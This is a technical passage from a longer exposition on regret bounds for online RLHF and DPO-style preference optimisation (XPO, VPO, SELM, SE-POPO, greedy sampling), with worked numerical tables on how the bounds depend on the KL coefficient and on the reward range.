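This is compatible with XPO's theorem, which bounds only the number of comparisons. When $\pi_{\rm ref}$ covers the good responses poorly, XPO can succeed with few annotations, but finding the policy that makes those annotations useful may take exponential computation. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that avoids the non-convex objective for linear softmax policies. It draws many responses from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and requests rewards only for pairs that differ in some new way from those already scored. Its running time is polynomial in the coverage ratio, so it is practical only when the reference policy is already reasonably good.

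### Picking the best round

Picking the policy with the highest $J$ requires extra validation annotations, which $T$ does not include. Win rates against a common opponent are also an imperfect guide to average reward, because doubling a large reward gap hardly changes the chance of winning.

The proof requires less than this. It bounds the average regret over all rounds, so a policy chosen from a random round has the same guarantee on average. The final policy, which developers usually deploy, has no guarantee of its own. Like the hopeful policy in the table, it might still be testing a bad response that annotators have not yet marked down. The XPO experiment reduced this risk by setting $\alpha$ to zero in its third and last round, which the theorem does not cover.

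## The guarantees for VPO and SELM, and the cost of large reward gaps

VPO and SELM also have regret theorems, and their proofs split the regret much as XPO's does. Unlike XPO's theorem, their theorems contain a factor that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. This factor comes from the way the algorithm pairs responses in VPO, and from a loose step in the proof in SELM. All three theorems also contain a factor exponential in the range of the rewards. A later algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids that factor under some strong assumptions.

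### VPO's theorem and its proof

Cen and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. That is, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle$, where the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ has length at most 1. The true parameter vector and all the fitted ones have length at most $C$, so every reward lies between $-C$ and $C$. With high probability, the regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

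$$e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},\qquad \kappa=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\rm cal}(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)},$$

leaving out logarithms. Growth with $\sqrt T$ is also what upper confidence bounds achieve in bandits with numerical rewards.

If $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$, then $\kappa=1$. Leaving rare responses out of $\pi_{\rm cal}$ raises $\kappa$ only slightly. In the three-response example, dropping $y_3$ raises it to 1.01. Taking calibration responses from a different model can raise $\kappa$ much more, because the ratio of $\pi_{\rm cal}$ to $\pi_{\rm ref}$ compounds over tokens. If $\pi_{\rm cal}$ makes each token of some 100-token response 10 per cent more likely than $\pi_{\rm ref}$ does, $\kappa$ is at least 14,000.

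The $\sqrt d$ somewhat understates the dependence on $d$. The proof treats the set of candidate rewards as finite, and the logarithm of its size is among the factors left out. For a fine grid over $d$ parameters, this logarithm is proportional to $d$, so for the full linear class the proof gives regret that grows like $d\sqrt T$, even after retuning $\alpha$.

Let $r_t$ be the reward that the policy $\pi_t$ implies. The regret splits into

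$$\sum_t\big[J^\star(r^\star)-J^\star(r_t)\big]+\sum_t\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r_t(x,y)-r^\star(x,y)\big].$$

The first sum is positive when the fitted rewards give too low an estimate of value. The bonus limits this sum, and the proof uses the same likelihood argument as XPO's.

The second sum measures how much each policy overestimates the reward of its own responses. Because rewards are linear, this error is the error in $\theta$ multiplied by the average feature vector of the policy's responses. In $d$ dimensions, that average can point in a substantially new direction in only about $d\log T$ rounds. In all other rounds, if the rewards for past responses are accurate, the reward for the current ones must also be fairly accurate.

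The proof must still show that past comparisons make the rewards of past responses accurate, and both exponentials enter in this step. Annotators reveal only differences between rewards. Since the average reward under $\pi_{\rm cal}$ is zero, a past policy's average reward equals the average difference in reward between one of its responses and one from $\pi_{\rm cal}$. But VPO never collects such pairs, because it draws both responses from the same policy. To use the pairs it does collect, the proof needs a limit on how rarely a past policy can produce the responses of $\pi_{\rm cal}$. With rewards between $-C$ and $C$, a policy can make a response at most $e^{2C/\beta}$ times rarer than it is under $\pi_{\rm ref}$. This multiplies the squared error by $\kappa e^{2C/\beta}$ and the regret by its square root, $\sqrt\kappa\,e^{C/\beta}$. The other factor, $e^{2C}$, comes from converting errors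 in win probabilities into errors in reward differences.

### Why the bound is weak when $\beta$ is small

With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given average shortfall grows with the square of this factor. The table gives both for several values of $\beta$. The last column is $e^{2C/\beta}$, the largest factor by which the optimal policy can raise any response's probability relative to $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

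| $\beta$ | Factor in the regret | Factor in the comparisons needed | Largest possible $\pi^\star/\pi_{\rm ref}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 400 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 3,000 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 160,000 | 26 billion | 490 million |
| 0.05 | 3.6 billion | $1.3\times10^{19}$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

A blind search that samples from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ should find any response that the optimal policy produces often within roughly the number of draws in the last column. VPO's bound allows $e^{4C}$ times as many, or 55 times as many for $C=1$, before counting the features. Deliberate exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small and the best responses are rare under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, but in that case the theorem guarantees nothing better than blind search.

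The factor at least partly reflects a real lack of information in the recorded pairs. In the earlier example with two responses, $a$ and $b$, and $\beta=0.05$, the centred rewards are 0.25 and −0.25, so $C=0.25$ and the limit $e^{2C/\beta}$ is about 22,000. The policy stuck on $b$ comes within a factor of two of that limit, which is why its pairs contain almost no information about $a$. Drawing the second response from $\pi_{\rm cal}$ would remove both $\kappa$ and $e^{C/\beta}$, because the recorded pairs would then be the ones the proof needs. With $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$, this is XPO's sampling rule.

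The theorem also does not show an advantage for VPO over a method with no bonus. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a bound for greedy sampling, which has no bonus, under the Bradley–Terry model. This bound also has a factor of order $e^{2/\beta}$ but grows only logarithmically with $T$, so optimism is not necessary for a guarantee that is allowed to be exponential in $1/\beta$.

Cen and colleagues ran their bandit tests where the factor is small. They used $\beta=1$ for a bandit with ten responses and $\beta=5$ for one with linear rewards, to make differences between methods easier to see. In the ten-response test, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gave every response a probability of at least 4 per cent, and the optimal policy could change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of 2.7. VPO's lower long-run regret in that test is evidence that the bonus can help, but no response was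 hard to find.

The theorem is no more useful than XPO's for setting $\alpha$ for language models. With $C=1$, $\beta=0.1$, $\kappa=1$, 4,000 features and 60,000 rounds, its formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.000007, ignoring constants, while the language-model experiments used 0.1 and 0.01.

The bound in their theorem for fixed datasets has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. It depends instead on how well the dataset covers the features of the optimal policy's responses, and it still has a factor of $e^{C}$ for the reward range.

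### The dependence on $\beta$ in SELM's theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for the XPO-like version of SELM, which pairs each new response with one from a fixed $\pi_{\rm ref}$. They credit the technique to XPO's authors and do not present it as a contribution. Besides assuming that the policy class contains the optimal policy, they require $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})|\le B$ for every policy and response. (They write $R_{\max}$ for this limit, which here means the reward range.) The regret is then at most of order

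$$\sqrt{d_{\rm PGEC}\;e^{2B}\;T\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

The coefficient $d_{\rm PGEC}$ plays the same role as the sequential extrapolation coefficient in XPO's general theorem. It is at most about $d$ for policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, linear in $d$ features.

A fair comparison with VPO's bound sets $B=V_{\max}/\beta$, which is XPO's corresponding limit on the log-ratio. This brings in $\beta$, whose absence from the bound makes it look better than VPO's. The factor $\sqrt{e^{2B}}$ is then $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, or about 22,000 with $V_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Substituting the constants that Zhang and colleagues choose in the appendix gives $e^{4B}$ under the root instead of $e^{2B}$, which raises the factor to 490 million.

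A more careful version of the same proof removes the problem. The exponential enters in a lemma that turns errors in predicted win probabilities into errors in log-ratios. The DPO loss multiplies every log-ratio by $\beta$, so the implicit rewards of two responses differ by at most $2\beta B=2V_{\max}$, and the logistic function is never flatter than it is at that point. The lemma leaves out this $\beta$ and allows for a difference of $2B$. Restoring it replaces $e^{4B}$ by $e^{4V_{\max}}/\beta^2$, and the $1/\beta^2$ cancels against a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the regret. The result is of order

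$$e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{d_{\rm PGEC}\,T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)},$$

where the exponential is about 7 for $V_{\max}=1$ at any $\beta$. The analysed version of SELM therefore has a guarantee much like XPO's, as one would expect from how similar the algorithms are.

### Why large reward gaps are expensive

Even without $\beta$ in the exponent, XPO's bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, and VPO's contains $e^{2C}$, where $2C$ is the full range of the rewards. Both factors arise because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends, so when one response nearly always wins, annotators' choices hardly depend on how much better it is.

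| Gap in reward | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 1 in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The last column grows like $e^{\text{gap}}$. The bounds in the proofs grow faster because they use squared errors in win probability, which don't account for how informative a rare upset is. The number of comparisons grows like $e^{4C}$ in VPO's proof, the exponential of twice the range, and like $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in XPO's.

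Large gaps are common wherever some answers are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{\text{gap}}$ is the odds that the better response wins. If annotators prefer a correct proof to a faulty one 999 times in 1,000, the gap is 6.9 and $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is already about $10^{12}$. More reliable feedback therefore makes the bound worse, even though it should be more useful.

Xie and colleagues called the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and pointed out that all earlier guarantees had it. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead attribute it to the choice of opponent. They argue that it limits the existing algorithms themselves, not just their analysis.

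For example, suppose two candidate responses have rewards of 10 and 11, and the reference policy's responses have reward 0. The candidates beat a reference response 99.995 and 99.998 per cent of the time. Annotators would have to compare each candidate with reference responses about 200,000 times to identify the better one with 95 per cent confidence. If they compared the candidates directly, the better one would win 73 per cent of the time, and the majority of only 11 comparisons would be right 95 per cent of the time.

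This is an objection to XPO's rule of always sampling the second response from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. As the policy improves, responses from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ become too weak for it to learn anything from the comparison. But there is a good reason to fix the policy that supplies the second response, since two responses from the same policy may both be the one that policy is stuck on. SE-POPO keeps the second policy fixed for a while and then replaces it with a better one.

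### How SE-POPO works

The name stands for self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimization. The algorithm has an inner loop, POPO, which trains against one opponent, and an outer loop that changes the opponent:

1. Make $\pi_{\rm ref}$ the first opponent, $\pi_{\rm sam}$.
2. Start a run of $T$ rounds from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. In each round, draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask an annotator which is better. Then compute the next policy from the run's comparisons.
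3. After the run, pick one of its policies at random. This becomes the next opponent.
4. Repeat step 2 against the new opponent, for $K$ runs in total, and return a random policy from the last run.

To compute each policy, POPO minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm sam}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The bonus is the win rate against the opponent that the policy predicts for itself. VPO's bonus is the best value that the policy implies, and it can grow without limit if the implied reward of one untested response does. A win rate cannot exceed 1. Raising a predicted gap from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 to it, so the algorithm has little incentive to imagine enormous rewards. The win rate also depends only on differences between rewards, so the bonus needs no calibration distribution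 to fix a zero point.

Evaluating this bonus requires fresh samples from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. Reweighting old samples made it unstable and led to very poor results. They therefore dropped the first reward and kept

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm sam}}\big[\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

The two versions provably differ by at most $\beta/2$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ of the policy that maximises the reward with no penalty.

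The shorter version is close to the bonus in XPO and SELM because it also pushes down the log-probability of the opponent's responses, but the strength of its push is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r)\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))$. The push is strongest when the implicit reward is zero, as at the start of training, and about 38 times weaker when the reward has fallen to −5. The push in XPO stays equally strong unless the comparisons or a clipping rule stop it.

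### Why the exponential factor disappears

The analysis first measures regret in win rates. In each round, it takes the best policy's chance of beating the opponent minus the current policy's chance. Chen and colleagues prove that against any fixed opponent the sum over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log(T/d)\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}+\beta T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

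where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate rewards and $\pi^\star$ here maximises the reward with no KL penalty. The proof follows VPO's but avoids both of its expensive conversions. The recorded pairs already contain one response from the opponent, so the proof does not have to change the distribution, and it never converts win rates to rewards. (Their theorem prints the formula for $\alpha$ upside down. The proof works with an $\alpha$ that grows like $\sqrt T$, as in VPO, and not with one that shrinks.)

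A good win rate against a weak opponent does not imply a high reward. By a second lemma, however, if a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. This holds because such a response wins at most about 73 per cent of the time. If the best response wins much more often than that, the difference in win rates is large. If it doesn't, all the reward gaps are moderate, and the logistic function is steep enough for them to produce clear differences in win rate.

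The outer loop provides a good enough opponent for this, so no run has to measure a large reward gap. Suppose the best response has reward 10 and the first opponent's responses have reward 0. The best response wins almost always, so a policy whose win rate is within 20 percentage points of the best wins about 80 per cent of the time. A response that wins that often has a reward of at least 1.4. It becomes the next opponent, and the next run gains about as much again. After seven runs the opponent is close to the best response, and comparisons in the last run can separate good responses from slightly better ones.

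With $K=\lceil R_{\max}\rceil$ runs, SE-POPO finds a policy with an average shortfall in reward of at most $\varepsilon$ from a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

again leaving out logarithms. The seventh power is the accumulated cost of the outer loop. In each run, the new opponent may fail to make progress on a fraction of prompts of order $R_{\max}\sqrt{d/T}$. Over $R_{\max}$ runs these fractions add up to $R_{\max}^2\sqrt{d/T}$, and a failure can cost as much as $R_{\max}$ in reward. The shortfall is therefore of order $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d/T}$, so each run needs about $dR_{\max}^6/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and there are $R_{\max}$ runs.

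When the reward range $R_{\max}$ is 5, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, while XPO's $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is about 490 million. When it is 10, the figures are 10 million and about $2\times10^{17}$. These figures show only how fast the two bounds grow with the reward range, because the bounds have different constants and measure the complexity of the problem differently.

### What SE-POPO's theorem assumes

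Like the other optimistic methods, SE-POPO must minimise its objective exactly in each round, and its candidate rewards must include the true one. Developers also need a rough estimate of $R_{\max}$ to choose the number of runs.

The condition on $\beta$ is more restrictive. SE-POPO's bound is on the reward alone, without a KL penalty, so any KL penalty during training limits the reward the policy can reach. Over the outer loop, this adds a shortfall of order $\beta R_{\max}^3\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\rm ref})$. If the best response has 100 tokens and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives each a probability of 0.3, the divergence is about 120. Keeping the extra shortfall below 0.1 then requires a $\beta$ below about 0.0008, even with $R_{\max}=1$. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in their experiments.

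The result's most limiting assumption is that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability is a logistic function of a reward gap, so $d$ is not the number of features in the reward and may be far larger. If a prompt has $N$ possible responses, one feature for each pair of responses is enough, so $d$ is at most $N^2$ however large the reward gaps are, and the exponential factor disappears. But for text, $N$ is far too large for this to help, and the usual solution is to assume that the reward is linear in a manageable number of features. An appendix extends the theorem to general preferences by replacing $d$ with another coefficient, but it doesn't bound that coefficient for linear rewards.

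The exponential can return in that case. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also measure regret in win rates but assume linear rewards with a parameter vector of length at most $S$. Their bound contains $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$, and reward gaps can be as large as $S$. The exponential appears because they estimate how uncertain each reward gap is, which again requires dividing by the slope of the logistic function. A different proof might avoid this, but SE-POPO's theorem does not establish whether that is possible for linear rewards.

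### What the experiments test

Some direct evidence supports the claim about weak opponents. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of iterative DPO with no bonus. One drew both responses from the current policy, and the other drew the second response from the initial model. After three rounds, the resulting models beat the initial model 91.2 and 89.4 per cent of the time, but their average rewards under the training reward model differed much more. The table gives −2.63 for same-policy pairs and −0.02 for mixed pairs, but these entries are almost certainly swapped, because the accompanying text describes the mixed pairs as the version that stopped improving, and plain iterative DPO scores −0.02 in the main results. If so, same-policy pairs raised the average reward from −3.35 to −0.02 between rounds two and three, while mixed pairs raised it only from −4.09 to −2.63. The close win rates also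 illustrate the problem, since comparison with a weak opponent hides most of this difference in reward.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues make the same comparison for their own method and reach the same conclusion, which supports the corrected reading. But the two results may not be independent, because their table gives average rewards of −4.09 and −2.63 for mixed pairs, identical to the figures from Chen and colleagues' experiment, even though the win rates differ.

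Neither experiment tests SE-POPO's outer loop. The version that Chen and colleagues trained uses the current policy as its own opponent in each of three rounds and resets the reference policy after every round, without long runs against a fixed opponent. They trained the DPO and XPO baselines in the same way, so the methods differ only in the bonus. With the weights they chose by tuning, SE-POPO's bonus was initially about 2.5 times as strong as XPO's, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the bonus's shape from the effect of its strength. They also did not vary the size of the reward gaps, which would be the natural way to test whether the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the gap for one method and polynomially for the other.

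## When sampling without a bonus fails and when it is enough

A bonus is worth adding only if the same algorithm does worse without one. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without a bonus can fail to make progress for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$. Since 2025, however, several groups have proved that greedy sampling, which collects comparisons from the policy that is best under the current reward estimate, has regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. That is slower than the $\sqrt T$ in the bounds for XPO, VPO and SELM. Both kinds of result are correct, and which one matters for a given training run depends mostly on $\beta$.

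### A response that online DPO never tries

Online DPO can fail for any $\beta$ below $(\log 2)/8$, or about 0.087, according to Proposition 2.1 in the XPO paper. For each such $\beta$, there is a problem with two responses where, with constant probability, every policy from the first $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/8.

In the example, response $a$ has reward 1 and response $b$ has reward 1/2. The reference policy produces $a$ with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and training can choose only between $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and the optimal policy $\pi^\star$. The proof has four steps:

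1. Online DPO starts at $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and draws both responses from it, so the chance that a pair contains $a$ is less than $2\varepsilon$.
2. If both responses are $b$, their log-ratios cancel and the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. The comparison gives no reason to leave $\pi_{\rm ref}$.
3. The next pair therefore comes from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ too. The chance that $a$ stays away for $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds is about $1/e$, or 37 per cent.
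4. A policy that always produced $a$ would earn a reward of 1 and pay a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)=1/8$, for a value of 7/8. The value of $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is $1/2+\varepsilon/2$, which is at most 3/4.

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the shortfall is close to 3/8.

The second step leaves a tie between the two policies, which Xie and colleagues break in favour of $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Gradient descent that starts at $\pi_{\rm ref}$ would also stay there, because the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair of identical responses is exactly zero. XPO's bonus instead breaks the tie in favour of $\pi^\star$, because $\pi^\star$ gives $b$ a lower log-probability. The next sample is then almost certainly $a$.

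The proposition's delays are short unless $\beta$ is very small, because $a$ is not especially rare. The same argument gives much longer delays in a harder example, where the rewards are 1 and 0 and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ produces $a$ with probability $e^{-7/(8\beta)}$. Always producing $a$ has a value of 1/8, while the value of $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is almost zero. The shortfall is again at least 1/8, but it lasts for $\tfrac12\exp(7/(8\beta))$ rounds.

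| $\beta$ | Probability of $a$ under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ in the proposition | Rounds without progress | Rounds in the harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 | 20 million |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 260 | $5\times10^{18}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 | $5\times10^{37}$ |

The first row lies outside the proposition as stated, although its proof works for $\beta$ up to about 0.18.

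Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the better-known weakness of offline DPO, which never samples from its own policy. Online DPO fails here even though it does sample from its own policy. RLHF with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning would also fail, because its data would not include $a$ either. Collecting the comparisons in large batches, as iterative DPO does, makes no difference, because the result depends on the total number of samples.

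### Why a KL penalty makes small errors cheap

Under this objective, the shortfall caused by a small reward error grows with the square of the error. The logarithmic results depend on this property, which ordinary bandit problems lack. By the closed form, the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ on one prompt is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^\star)$. If $\pi$ is optimal for a slightly wrong reward, this is approximately the variance of the reward error divided by $2\beta$.

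Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, with $\beta=1$. Overestimating one of them by 0.1 adds 0.00125 to the regret per round, and overestimating it by 0.01 adds a hundredth as much. Without a KL penalty, the algorithm always picks the response that looks best, so an error of 0.01 can add the full 0.01.

After $t$ informative comparisons, a typical error is about $1/\sqrt t$. If the regret per round is proportional to the error, the total over $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt T$, or 490 for 60,000 rounds. If it is proportional to the squared error, the total is about $\log T$, or 11. However, the squared error is divided by $\beta$, so it gives a smaller regret than the error itself only once errors fall below $\beta$, which takes around $1/\beta^2$ comparisons for each thing to be learned.

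Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use this property in an optimistic algorithm. Their setting is simpler than DPO's, because the algorithm samples one response per round and observes its reward with some noise. It fits a reward $\hat R$ by least squares, adds a bonus to each response according to how uncertain its reward is, and samples the next response from the optimal policy for the sum. The uncertainty of a response is

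$$U_t(x,y)=\sup_{R_1,R_2}\frac{|R_1(x,y)-R_2(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(R_1(x_i,y_i)-R_2(x_i,y_i)\big)^2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ range over the candidate rewards and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator positive. $U_t$ is large when two candidates nearly agree on all past responses but disagree about this one.

The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the largest possible sum of $\min(1,U_t^2)$ over $T$ rounds, across all sequences of prompts and responses. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the number of times that new data can surprise the model. If the reward is linear in $d$ features, $d_E$ is of order $d\log T$. If each of $N$ responses can have any reward regardless of the others, $d_E$ is of order $N\log T$, because the model has to learn about each response separately.

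For rewards between 0 and 1, their regret is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,d_E\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards, which must include the true one. Halving $\beta$ only doubles this bound.

The proof uses optimism to bound regret with data from the current policy. Regret in a round is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared reward error over the responses of a policy somewhere between the current one and $\pi^\star$. The algorithm has no data from that intermediate policy. But if the estimated reward is at least as high as the true reward for every response, the average is no larger under the intermediate policy than under the current one. Without optimism, the proof has to convert errors under one policy into errors under another, which makes the regret bound much looser when the policies differ a lot.

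Nobody can compute this bonus for a language model, because it requires $U_t$ for every response. XPO, VPO and SELM avoid computing it but have no logarithmic bound. Xie and colleagues say only that tighter bounds should be possible for XPO when $\beta$ is large.

### What greedy sampling costs

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the bonus and learns from comparisons. In each round, the algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and switches to the optimal policy for the fitted reward. It samples the same way as XPO with $\alpha=0$, but it fits an explicit reward.

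The argument depends on a one-line lemma. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any candidate reward satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

Every candidate policy gives some probability to each response that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ can produce, and none can raise the probability of a response that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ almost never produces by more than a fixed factor. A policy with a KL penalty therefore keeps exploring even if it was not designed to, whereas a bandit algorithm without the penalty can drop an arm for good after one bad draw.

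Under the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\log(|\mathcal R|T/\delta)$, where $d_E$ is an eluder dimension defined on reward differences. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* tracks the constants in their proof and obtains a larger factor, $(1/\beta)e^{2/\beta}$, in place of $e^{1/\beta}$. This larger factor is about 7 at $\beta=1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$.

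They also show that pessimism is unnecessary for a fixed dataset. The policy that is optimal for the fitted reward comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value after a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon$. This number again includes a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, and the data must cover the responses of $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

The second setting allows any pattern of preferences, including cycles that no reward function can represent, so training is modeled as a game between two policies. Each tries to produce the preferred response and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The regret in a round is the policy's value at equilibrium minus the current policy's value against the best possible opponent. Greedy sampling has logarithmic regret here too, but the constants in the proof grow like $e^{9/\beta}$.

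The 2026 paper removes the eluder dimension from these bounds. Its proof applies the ratio lemma twice. Any two candidate policies differ by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ on any response, so data from every earlier policy are informative about the responses of every later one. After $t$ rounds the average squared error is therefore at most of order $e^{2/\beta}/t$, however complicated the class of rewards. Summing over rounds gives a regret of order

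$$\frac1\beta\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|T}{\delta}$$

for the Bradley–Terry model, and the same with $e^{3/\beta}$ for general preferences. If one keeps the eluder dimension, the exponential for general preferences falls to $e^{1/\beta}$.

The same paper also analyses optimistic algorithms that learn from comparisons. Their regret is at most of order $d_E/\beta$ or $\sqrt{d_E T}$, whichever is smaller, leaving out logarithms. Greedy sampling has the better bound when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than $d_E$, and optimism has the better bound otherwise. For a run of 60,000 rounds and ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound at $\beta=1$ if $d_E$ is above roughly 80. At $\beta=0.5$ the threshold is 600, and at $\beta=0.1$ it is 5 billion. Nobody knows the eluder dimension of a large language model, and it can be enormous for rich classes, so even at $\beta=0.1$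 it is unclear which bound is better.

Comparing upper bounds can also mislead, because one algorithm's bound may be looser. But a small simulation in the paper supports the ordering. It has three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, and the algorithms observe rewards directly for 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than Zhao and colleagues' algorithm when $\beta$ was large or moderate. As $\beta$ fell towards 0.0005, greedy sampling could keep mostly choosing a poor response, and the optimistic algorithm had lower regret.

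Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with six responses, only at $\beta=1$, and found that greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism. They used comparisons instead of direct rewards and chose fairly small bonuses by hand, so their optimistic methods may have wasted fewer rounds than those in the other experiment. Neither experiment involves a language model.

### The exponential is real

Proposition 2.1 also applies to Wu and colleagues' algorithm. While the current policy is $\pi_{\rm ref}$, sampling the second response from the current policy is the same as sampling it from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and the likelihood has the same tie as the DPO loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the proposition gives a total regret of about 2 over its six rounds. This is far below the greedy bound, which is more than $5\times10^{18}$, so the two results are consistent.

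The gap narrows in the harder example, where the regret at $\beta=0.05$ is about 2.5 million. Moving the probability of $a$ closer to $e^{-1/\beta}$ also makes the delay longer and the shortfall smaller. The worst-case regret of greedy sampling must therefore grow almost as fast as $e^{1/\beta}$. A better proof might reduce the exponent from $2/\beta$ to near $1/\beta$, but no proof can remove the exponential growth without further assumptions.

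"Logarithmic regret" describes how regret grows with $T$ when $\beta$ is fixed. At $\beta=0.1$, the greedy bound is about 5 billion before its logarithms are included. No policy in this setting can lose more than 2 per round, so the bound gives no information about a run of 60,000 comparisons, or even a billion. XPO's bound on the two-response example doesn't have this large factor because it depends on coverability, which is at most 2 there.

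### Replacing the exponential with an assumption about coverage

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for greedy sampling that is not exponential in $1/\beta$. It assumes that each response has $d$ known features $\phi$ and that the chance of $y$ beating $y'$ is a logistic function of $\phi(y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(y')$. The unknown matrix $\Theta$ changes sign when transposed, so the chances of $y$ beating $y'$ and of $y'$ beating $y$ add up to one. The model allows cyclic preferences, so the paper uses the same kind of game regret as Wu and colleagues.

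Their argument uses only the strong convexity of the penalty, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. It therefore works for many penalties besides the KL divergence, and it shows that the squared cost of errors isn't peculiar to KL. In the notation used here, the regret of greedy sampling is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}},\;\frac{d^2\sqrt T\,\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\}.$$

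This leaves out a constant for the slope of the logistic function, and that constant can still be exponential in the strength of the preferences. As $\beta$ falls, the first expression grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$, and eventually the second expression, which does not depend on $\beta$, applies instead.

The new quantity $C_{\min}$ measures how well an exploration policy covers the features. The algorithm must have this policy from the start and draws the second response in each pair from it. $C_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the policy, so it is small if the policy rarely covers some direction in feature space.

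If each response in the two-response problem has its own feature, $C_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarer response under the exploration policy. When a coin flip chooses the response, $C_{\min}$ is 1/2 and greedy sampling learns quickly. When the exploration policy is $\pi_{\rm ref}$, $C_{\min}$ is $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ and the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ returns. So greedy sampling avoids the lower bound in the coin-flip case because a separate policy explores.

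Lee and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible for language models because developers often collect responses from several models or at several temperatures. This makes the responses more varied but doesn't guarantee that they include the missing kind. The bound is also far too large to use directly. $C_{\min}$ is at most $1/d$, so with 4,000 features the first expression is above $10^{18}$ even at $\beta=1$.

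### Counting only the top-ranked response

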